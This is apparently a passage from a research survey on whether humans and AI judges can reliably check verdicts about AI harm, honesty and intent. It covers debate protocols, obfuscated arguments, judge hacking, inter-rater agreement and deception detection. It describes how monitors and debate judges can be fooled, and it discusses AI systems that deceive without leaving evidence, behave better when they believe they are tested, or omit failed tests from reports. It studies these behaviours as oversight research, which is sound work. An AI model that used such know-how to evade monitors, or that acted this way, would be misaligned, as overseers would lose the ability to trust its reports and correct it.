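Leike used shopping as evidence that people can judge what they couldn't make. Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion from it in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't notice the fault when he bought the object because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix it.

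One of his examples is a desk and chair that hold the neck at a bad angle. People adjust to the angle without noticing, and when their necks hurt hours later, the cause isn't obvious. He also argues that even if an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best for him, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

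A customer who receives a large program from a contractor has to find out whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools can help in principle, but Wentworth thinks that stating the requirements precisely enough is usually at least as much work as writing the program. He also expects that a security expert would distrust the assumptions behind the result.

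Wentworth's general claim is that whatever is easy to check is easy to outsource, but that what is easy to check seldom includes everything the buyer cares about. A critic accused him of moving without justification from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that all the important ones are. Wentworth replied that he doesn't need the stronger claim, because if people's survival depends on even one property that they can't check, they can't safely leave alignment to the system. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concept of a human being matches ours in unfamiliar situations.

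The defenders answer that many properties that reduce risk are easy to check, and that AI would be more dangerous if they weren't. Even with a chair, a buyer can easily tell that it bears their weight and has a backrest and no sharp edges. They also point out that the original claim is comparative, so an unnoticed fault in a fridge counts against the claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than finding the fault.

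The defenders are right about the comparison, and Wentworth's household examples don't refute it. But a developer who trains monitors on checked verdicts also needs the checks to be accurate in absolute terms. When a judge is already right 98% of the time, checks that wrongly overturn even a small share of its correct verdicts can add more errors than they remove. A checker can be much better at judging harm than at writing a harmless business plan and still overturn too many correct verdicts.

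One defender argued that even partial detection of deception is useful, because developers who catch the simpler forms learn that their training produces deceptive models and can stop or change it. If the misses are random, a monitor that catches 40% of deceptive acts would miss all ten acts by the same system only about 0.6% of the time. But if the monitor catches only acts that leave plain evidence, a system that never leaves any could deceive people any number of times without being caught. Another commenter compared this to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which looked like an excellent investment until it collapsed.

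### Outputs that people can't check

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that people couldn't inspect the output of an AI system far more capable than they are and tell whether its consequences would be good. The system would consider options that people would never think of, and its outputs would affect a world that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

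He is most concerned with what he calls pivotal acts, which are drastic enough to prevent anyone from later building a catastrophic AI system. He argues that if people could foresee every effect of a system's plan, the system would have to be much weaker than people in that domain. So he thinks no output could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check first.

People can sometimes check what they couldn't have produced, as with Anthropic's proof of VP≠VNP. But a proof checker only has to confirm that a proof is valid, while someone who checks a plan has to predict what will happen when people carry it out.

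However, many verdicts don't require predictions. If an agent has deleted a company's backups, the checker can see the damage, so this part of Yudkowsky's argument matters mainly for harm that hasn't happened yet, as with the home-care plan. His point about deception is a bigger problem for verdicts. A system that understands its situation can choose what it shows people to mislead them, including about its abilities and whether it understands its situation, so a checker that sees only the system's behaviour can't be sure of its intent. How much a checker can learn from other evidence is an empirical question.

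Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim about checking is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it conflicts with practical experience in almost every field of research and development. He also doubts that anyone needs a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating the risks convincingly. People would then check many modest contributions instead of one enormous plan. He also expects researchers to be able to study how AI systems might fake good behaviour before the systems are dangerous.

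Christiano's point about gradual progress is persuasive, but his appeal to experience is weaker. In most fields, bad work eventually fails in use, and people learn what to check from those failures. Christiano concedes in the same essay that alignment may be different, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it and may get no clear warning until it is too late.

A formal result also supports Wentworth and Yudkowsky's view. Ball and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can distinguish some harmful outputs of AI models from safe ones. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. Where they occur, asking for a plainer output doesn't help, because a filter that rejected every output it couldn't clear would reject the safe ones too.

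## The view that easy checking has to be built and has limits

Other researchers expect checking to be easy for some verdicts and hard for others, depending on what the verdict is about and what help the checker gets. On this view, developers have to provide that help, for example by running experiments that could prove a judge wrong or designing debates that a dishonest debater can't exploit. Some questions may stay hard to check even with that help.

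### Testing a claim and thinking about it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this position on alignment research in a 2025 essay about automating it. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Most science is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics expose many of its mistakes, and people have a good record of evaluating it. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people think and argue about a claim but never get to see the answer. He considers "humans think about it" a comparatively weak test, because disagreements in these fields last much longer than in the empirical sciences.

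Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is empirical and that people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, such as working out which threats matter or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. He suggests automating empirical research first and using it to test methods of oversight, which could then help people evaluate conceptual research.

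Most verdicts on AI systems are partly empirical and partly conceptual. In the pharmacy case, searching the log is empirical, while setting the threshold of harm is conceptual. Judging intent also involves both. Rerunning the session with a warning about an inspection is an experiment, but more reruns won't settle whether the resulting pattern amounts to an intention to deceive, so somebody still has to argue that it does.

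Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the physics, or can find out who wrote it and how. A developer can check each of an AI judge's verdicts, or can test the judge on transcripts with known answers and then trust it on the rest. People rely heavily on evidence about process with human colleagues, whom they usually know to be trying to do good work. They have less of this evidence for AI systems. A judge that catches lies planted by experimenters may still miss lies that arise on their own.

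### How little a judge has to read

In theory, a debate can take very little of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their main technique, cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole computation behind its answer, including every intermediate result, and the other points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the pointer and checks only that step.

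If the computation is a circuit of *s* simple logic gates, the pointer takes log₂ *s* bits and the check takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits for a computation with about a million gates. The judge can't manage with many fewer. Someone who reads *k* bits, even choosing each one based on the bits already read, can be influenced by at most 2^*k* positions, so a question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of its data requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits of this order is enough for essentially every problem that efficient debate can settle.

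This looks promising for verdicts on long agent logs, but bits are a poor measure of human effort, because a judge may need a lot of context to decide whether a single line is a threat. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the faulty step if there is one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters can't always do this. In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They report that a dishonest debater could often build a flawed argument in which neither side could locate the flaw. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

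Suppose an AI agent moves a hospital's patient records to new software in 1,000 logged actions, and a judge concludes that none of them exposed the records to outsiders. The verdict is right only if the judge is right about every action. If each assessment independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The verdict is probably wrong, but an opponent who doesn't know where the error is and challenges one action at random will fail 999 times in 1,000. Anyone watching a debate made up of such challenges would see the judge's defender win almost every exchange.

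A strong opponent would notice an obvious leak. The problem arises when each action is hard to assess, so the opponent has good reason to doubt the whole verdict but knows no better than anyone else which action to attack.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

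Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. A debater who does this many times for a wrong answer can rely on many false subclaims without knowing which are false.

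Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge can't reject every long argument. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped, less than half of the tree already had about 30 nodes, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about the final claims to favour the honest side. The honest debater can't always write everything out, either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument which is short in a form an AI system can check may be infeasibly long in a form people can judge.

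Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They also observe that experts are often justifiably confident without being able to explain why in steps a layperson could check. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts might recognise an evasive answer this way, and debate would do little to support their verdict.

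### Making the prover answer for the doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
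4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of any error she exposes in Bob's probabilities, but only if she gets its direction right. In the hospital case, Bob can say that the judge's assessment of each action is 99.9% likely to be right. Unless Alice knows where the error is, she can't show that any of these figures is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But together they imply that the verdict is probably wrong, so her case fails without Bob having to name the bad action.

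Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses, as long as she makes only a few subclaims at a time, because the computation he needs grows exponentially with their number. However, Bob can defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. Alice can count on winning with a correct argument only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and the argument is stable.

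An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. (The first version of the theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three later co-authors corrected in a July 2026 revision.) The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic has to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the critic picks these at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being discredited and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4.

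The same calculation gives very different values for other arguments.

| Argument | *ρ* | Chance that the conclusion changes if each part is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, when two-thirds of studies agree | 4 | at most 4% |
| A majority, when 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | up to 50% |
| Two premises, both needed | 2 | at most 2% |
| 1,000 steps, all needed | 1,000 | up to 100% |

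The hospital verdict is in the last row. Repeatedly halving the log doesn't help much, because each split has a *ρ* of 2 and these values multiply, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds. So when flaws are hard to locate, a verdict that nothing harmful happened anywhere is among the least stable, even though debate seemed well suited to it.

A verdict about intent might be more stable and still be hard to check. Suppose experimenters rerun the task 80 times with the agent that left a failed test out of its report. The agent leaves out the failure in 31 of the 40 runs where a release depends on the report, but in only 5 of the 40 where it doesn't. That difference would remain even if several transcripts were misread. But a verdict of intent also requires the premise that an agent with this pattern leaves out failures in order to get programs released.

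With two premises, *ρ* is 2, so the argument is stable. But stability only limits how much errors grow. If people misjudge the second premise 30% of the time, the verdict may be wrong at least that often. Alice may not know whether the premise is true either, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that she wins. The 80 runs also come from a single model, so they may all be misleading in the same way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

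*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice now states which subclaims are true. Bob wins if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he challenges a subclaim chosen by a weighted random draw. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of papers agree with her when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts are then mislabelled, so one random challenge to those papers has at least a 25% chance of finding a false label, and ten have at least a 94% chance. The protocol's guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee holds only on average.

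Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge, including where they go wrong.

### When the judge is wrong

Debate protocols usually end with a small question that a person answers. Random mistakes in these answers do limited damage, because the designer can ask several people or repeat the debate. Systematic mistakes are worse because, as Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge takes any apology from an AI system as a sign of honesty. A debater defending a deceptive assistant would try to end the debate on the message in which the assistant apologised. The judge could then get most debates wrong, even if they were right about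 nearly every other message.

Systematic errors in judging could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this "judge hacking" in a 2026 paper. Judges may not notice when it happens. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), only 13 of 194 explanations from judges of deliberately biased debates referred to a bias.

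In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) suggests a way to make debate robust to some of these errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that share with answers of his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when she has an argument that holds under every such replacement.

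It is hard to decide which questions a judge's error rate should cover. A judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions may err on most of the odd ones that trained debaters raise. Irving notes that developers can see these odd questions by watching the debates, but must still assume an error rate for them.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure *ε* without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers for some questions. Developers could also raise *ε* until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, though he said this option was not "amazing". Dai also worried that Bob could reject exactly the answers that matter. If *ε* is 1% and there are a million questions, Bob can replace 10,000 answers, possibly including every answer relevant to whether a particular agent lied. Alice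 would then lose even when her verdict was correct.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but they help only if jurors make different mistakes. If seven jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40% on some question, the majority is right only 29% of the time, even if their remaining errors are independent. The jury then does worse than a single juror.

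AI jurors seem to share many of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between jurors' errors on one benchmark at 0.94–0.97 for juries made of copies of a Qwen3 model, and at 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their jurors' errors had been independent.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need in order to base a safety case on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To reward the right behaviour, the developer needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and some guarantee that training explores enough of the debaters' possible strategies. For the model to learn that behaviour, training has to continue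 during use and the stakes have to be low. Buhl and colleagues conclude that such a safety case would not be strong with current techniques. The low-stakes assumption is more plausible for routine monitoring of a chatbot than for a verdict that decides whether a company releases a powerful model.

### Where the three views part

The optimists, the sceptics and the researchers in between disagree mainly on five points.

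1. Whether a verdict has a settled answer. Leike's plans assume that it does, Wentworth doubts that people could always recognise one, and Carlsmith's account suggests that disagreement will last wherever thinking is the only test.
2. Whether the checker can see what decides the verdict. Christiano expects checkers to have plenty to go on, and Yudkowsky expects a capable system to mislead them. In between, the answer depends on which logs and experiments developers provide.
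3. Whether critiques and debate help. Leike and Christiano are more confident than Wentworth that people will recognise a flaw once somebody points to it, and with obfuscated arguments nobody knows where to point.
4. Whether judges stay reliable when training or search selects outputs that satisfy them. Christiano is hopeful if evaluators have enough time and good critics, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
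5. Whether the checker's errors differ from those of whoever gave the verdict. Shared blind spots are a particular risk when both are AI models with similar training.

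## Whether verdicts on harmfulness have a settled answer to check

A checker can only be right or wrong about a verdict if the question has a right answer. In mathematics this is rarely in doubt. But people who have read the same reply carefully often disagree about whether it is harmful, and this doesn't always mean that one of them is mistaken.

### How two careful raters can disagree

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how tracking apps hide on a phone. The assistant replies that they often pose as a calculator or a system service, and explains where they still show up in the phone's settings.

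Whether this reply is harmful depends on who is likely to ask as well as on the text. Many will be afraid that a partner is tracking them, but a few will want to track a partner. It also depends on what the reply adds to what these people already know. An abuser has probably read about the disguises on the app's own website, while a frightened person may not know where to look. Finally, the verdict depends on the standard the rater applies.

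Two raters could agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts. Suppose both think that 95 of every 100 people who ask are worried about being tracked and that the other five want to track someone. One rater judges the reply by whether it does more good than harm, and calls it harmless. The other follows a rule that an assistant must never help with covert surveillance, and calls it harmful because it will help some of the five. A checker who receives the verdict "harmful, because the reply describes disguises" can confirm that the reply does describe them, but can't tell whether the verdict is right without knowing which standard applies.

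A verdict on harm can depend as much on the rest of the conversation as on the reply. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) argue in *MHSafeEval*, a test of AI systems as mental health counsellors, that the same words from a counsellor can mean different things clinically, depending, for example, on whether the counsellor or the client started the harmful line of conversation.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between raters to three sources. Raters may misunderstand the task, for instance by labelling the whole exchange when they should label only the reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. Or the raters may have different values. A checker can correct a misunderstanding, but an ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and a conflict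 of values needs some way to decide whose standard applies. Developers usually take a majority vote, which doesn't reveal the cause of the disagreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, researchers usually measure how often raters agree. As with the NeurIPS committees, raw agreement can overstate how much raters have in common, especially when most items are safe. If two raters each call 90% of items safe at random, both will say "safe" on 81% of items and "harmful" on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

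Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 86% of items, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Kappa is this low because the raters share few flags. If each flags ten of 100 replies, 86% agreement means that they disagree about 14. Each has therefore flagged seven that the other passed, and both have flagged only three of the same replies. Random flagging would give them one in common on average. If each rater had flagged half the replies instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72.

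When violations are very rare, a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on violations involving file reading, but −0.01 on tampering with system settings, which the agents hardly ever did. A low kappa may therefore mean that the sample contains too few violations to test the judge.

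### Where raters agree and where they don't

Four studies from 2026 show how much agreement about harm varies.

- Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLM judges assess replies to about 350 prompts. Most prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned violence, crime and other overt harm.
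- Lee and colleagues compared an LLM judge with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues.
- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested whether chatbots break rules against behaviour such as flattering users or claiming to have a body. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people on each.
- Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had two LLM judges and three people score 80 samples of models' reasoning and answers. They rated severity from 1 to 5 under each of twenty principles, and counted 4 or more as unsafe.

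| Study | What the raters judged | Raters compared | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Safety of regulated advice and decisions | LLM judges | 74% | −0.04 |
| | Safety of replies on violence and crime | LLM judges | 92% | 0.60 |
| Lee and colleagues | Harm by a counsellor | LLM judge and experts | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Huang and colleagues | Breach of a specific rule | LLM judge and people | 87% | 0.71 |
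| | | People | 89% | 0.76 |
| Li, Hou and colleagues | Severity under each principle | LLM judges and people | 85–87% | 0.71–0.74 |
| | | People | 81–84% | 0.62–0.68 |

The figures for agreement beyond chance are kappas, except that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for more than two raters. The table gives their results for English. For *Chain of Risk*, raw agreement means that raters chose exactly the same score out of five.

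The counselling judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of dialogues and the *EUDAIMONIA* judge agreed with people on 86.7% of replies, yet the kappas are 0.33 and 0.71. The mix of labels explains much of this difference. The counselling dialogues came from a deliberate search for harmful conversations, so few of them were harmless. The published precision and recall imply that this expert called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with the expert 90% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

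The same arithmetic shows that the judge was bad at recognising harmless dialogues. It labelled as harmful five of the nine that this expert considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the other expert did. The two experts must also have disagreed on at least 16 of the 86 dialogues on which both gave a verdict. When Lee and colleagues had a second LLM judge reassess the counsellors' individual replies, the two judges agreed on only 41–62% of them, depending on the counsellor model. Both judges were small models, so stronger ones might agree more.

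The type of harm matters too. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that it is unsafe for a language model to give such advice at all. The other judges were far more lenient. Yet when the researchers reworded the replies, Haiku's safety verdicts were the most stable of the six judges' after correcting for chance (alpha of 0.65). Haiku seems to have applied a different standard consistently, and a checker can't call that an error without first deciding whether chatbots should give financial advice.

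Other disagreements in the same study were plain mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an English reply safe although it lacked warnings, then labelled the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked them. At least one of those verdicts is wrong under any standard, and a checker who saw both could point this out.

Judges agree more about things they can see in the text. On the prompts about violence and crime, alpha was 0.90 for whether the assistant had refused, 0.60 for whether the reply was safe, and 0.03 for whether it was culturally sensitive. The pattern is milder in *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, where GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.71 on harmful instructions to 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. Human raters also have trouble with borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which used prompts that a strong safety classifier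 had misclassified, annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.55.

Raters sometimes broadly agree about which replies are worse but disagree about how bad a reply must be to count as harmful. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 responses for harm. An LLM judge ranked the responses fairly similarly (correlation of 0.63), but its scores were 18.4 points higher on average. If both used the same cut-off, the judge would call many responses harmful that the experts would pass. Asking a checker which of two replies is worse might therefore work better than asking whether one reply is harmful, although a monitor eventually needs a threshold.

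Easy decisions probably inflate the high kappas in *Chain of Risk*. The raters scored every sample under all twenty principles, and almost anybody can see that a question about poisoning food has nothing to do with intellectual property. The LLM judges also agreed with people more than the people agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that the judges are more accurate. A judge that gives typical answers can get this result if each person departs from those answers in a different way.

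### Written standards

In the two studies with high kappas, raters applied detailed written rules. With such rules, raters can ask "does this reply break rule 4?" instead of "is this reply harmful?". If rule 4 bans explaining how to disguise software that monitors someone else's phone, the two raters in the tracking example should reach the same verdict, and a checker can confirm it by comparing the reply with the rule.

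How much this helps depends on the rule. Huang and colleagues ran a second study on 180 new replies, with 20 for each of nine rules. The kappa between people was 0.73 overall, and between people and the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it was 0.65. On whether a chatbot had invented personal details about itself, the judge reached 0.95. On flattery it reached only 0.44, although people agreed with one another at 0.76. To apply the flattery rule, a rater has to decide how much praise a message deserves, so the rule leaves much of the original judgement in place. (With so few replies per rule, these figures are rough.)

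Different judges can also read the same rule differently. Huang and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same rubrics and compared them on almost 90,000 verdicts. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.49 to 0.72. Under the rule against "engagement hooks" (attempts to keep a user talking), GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of replies and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%. The researchers had repeatedly revised the rubrics until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, which partly explains Claude's good agreement with people. Another judge can't be expected to agree with people as well using the same rubrics.

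Longer and more general standards leave more room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied. Pairs of judges agreed 68–77% of the time, with an overall kappa of 0.42. The prompts forced trade-offs between values, so they were harder than ordinary requests, but the researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from oversights.

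In one of these cases, the assistant wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in it and judged it compliant. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that deliberately omitting two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. Both judges had read the curriculum correctly, so a checker would have to decide whether a rule about accuracy covers omissions.

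Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed some legal methods in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and had five models judge whether real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or in light of their purpose, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. However, the narrow and broad methods sometimes lead to opposite verdicts, so greater agreement under either method does not show which verdict is right.

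A literal reading can also defeat the purpose of a rule. One LLM judge was told to look for false claims about a particular subject, but the reply it was grading discussed a different one. The judge noted that the reply had failed to address the question, then passed it because it contained no claims about the right subject. A checker would uphold this verdict if asked whether the judge followed its instructions, but would overturn it if asked whether the reply was any good.

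Literal judges will report too few failures when a rule is too narrow, as here, and too many when it is too broad, for instance by failing a history lesson that quotes offensive language. Developers can add a clause each time they find such a case, but they won't foresee them all. They could instead let the checker depart from the wording when the wording seems to miss the rule's purpose. This would raise the correction rate, but probably also the false-overturn rate, because the checker could then replace the written standard with its own.

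A standard can therefore settle whether behaviour breaks its rules, but not whether that behaviour causes harm. Huang and colleagues say that breaking one of their rules marks behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm to a user. If a rule against flattery turns out to prevent no harm, a checker could correctly confirm every violation without improving safety.

### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

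High agreement doesn't show that verdicts are correct, since raters can share a mistake. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three versions of one judge with different prompts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.75, but the automated pipeline's final labels agreed with a human rater at only 0.56. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges rated more responses as appropriate than the stricter of two clinicians did, so adding more such judges wouldn't have removed the leniency. But the clinicians agreed with each other at only 0.47, so it's unclear how strict a judge should be.

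Disagreement between people also limits how precisely anyone can test a checker. In the larger *EUDAIMONIA* study, two people with the same rubric disagreed on 13.3% of replies. If every reply has a right label, one of the two is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 6.7%. That is far too high for testing a checker on the verdicts of a judge that is right 98% of the time. More raters would average out careless mistakes but wouldn't resolve a disagreement about the standard.

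In the four main studies, each rater judged the material for themselves, and the researchers then compared the results. None of the studies tested checking, which would mean giving a rater someone else's verdict, with its reasons, and measuring whether the rater could tell if it was right.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) comes closer, on a different subject. An LLM judge graded answers about the rules for shipping dangerous goods, and two experts reviewed its assessments instead of grading the answers afresh. The experts agreed with each other 96% of the time about whether the judge's scores were valid (kappa of 0.79), but only 66% of the time about the quality of its explanations (kappa of 0.12). The low agreement about explanations is discouraging, because checking a verdict can only improve on judging afresh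 if the reasons given for it help. No comparison group graded the answers unaided, so the experts may have agreed about the scores partly because both deferred to the judge.

To test the gap directly for harm, experimenters could give all raters the same written standard and divide them into two groups. One group would see only the replies. The other would also see a verdict with reasons, which the experimenters had made wrong in a known share of cases. The experimenters could then compare the groups' accuracy and time per reply, and measure how often the second group corrected wrong verdicts and overturned right ones. The correct labels would have to come from a larger panel. Results for replies on which the panel disagreed should be reported separately, since there may be no error for a checker to find in those cases.

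## Whether a checker can see what decides honesty and intent

People who disagree about whether a reply is harmful have often seen the same facts and applied different standards. Honesty and intent have clearer standards, but the transcript may not contain the facts needed to judge either.

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. The intent behind an action is the goal it serves. To check a judgement of honesty or intent, a checker has to know something about what the AI system believed or was trying to achieve, but a transcript records only what the system wrote and did.

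### One false sentence, three explanations

Suppose a hotel's AI assistant tells someone that the pool will be open all week, when builders are about to drain it. The statement is a mistake if the assistant relied on an out-of-date web page, role-play if a trainee asked it to play a careless receptionist, and a lie if it had read the builders' notice and hid the news so that a guest wouldn't book elsewhere.

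The full conversation would reveal the role-play, because it would include the trainee's request. It would help less in telling a mistake from a lie. Suppose a judge returns the verdict "dishonest, because the assistant opened the builders' notice before it replied". The checker can confirm from the log that the assistant opened the notice. But language models sometimes overlook a line in a long document, and the log would look the same if the assistant had done so here.

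Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this trace can help a checker. If the assistant wrote that mentioning the builders would lose the booking, the checker has strong evidence of a lie. If it wrote nothing of the kind, the checker learns much less, because models often leave out what influenced them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint about the answer to a question. The hint frequently changed the model's answer, but the model mentioned it in its reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

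Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones by their activations.

Finally, developers can rerun the conversation with different incentives, as in the earlier example of the agent that left out a failed test mainly when a release depended on its report. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a similar experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They edited models' reasoning to add or remove the thought that the situation was a test. Models lied, withheld information or broke rules more often without that thought than with it. So some of their good behaviour depended on believing they were in a test, which a checker couldn't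 have learned from any single transcript.

### Why confident labels are scarce

An experimenter can measure how well a checker judges honesty only on cases where someone already knows whether the AI system was lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such cases for strategic deception, the most dangerous kind of dishonesty. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The paper covers automated detectors, but the same problem applies to people and LLM judges, because nobody can calculate a checker's correction rate or false-overturn rate without correct labels.

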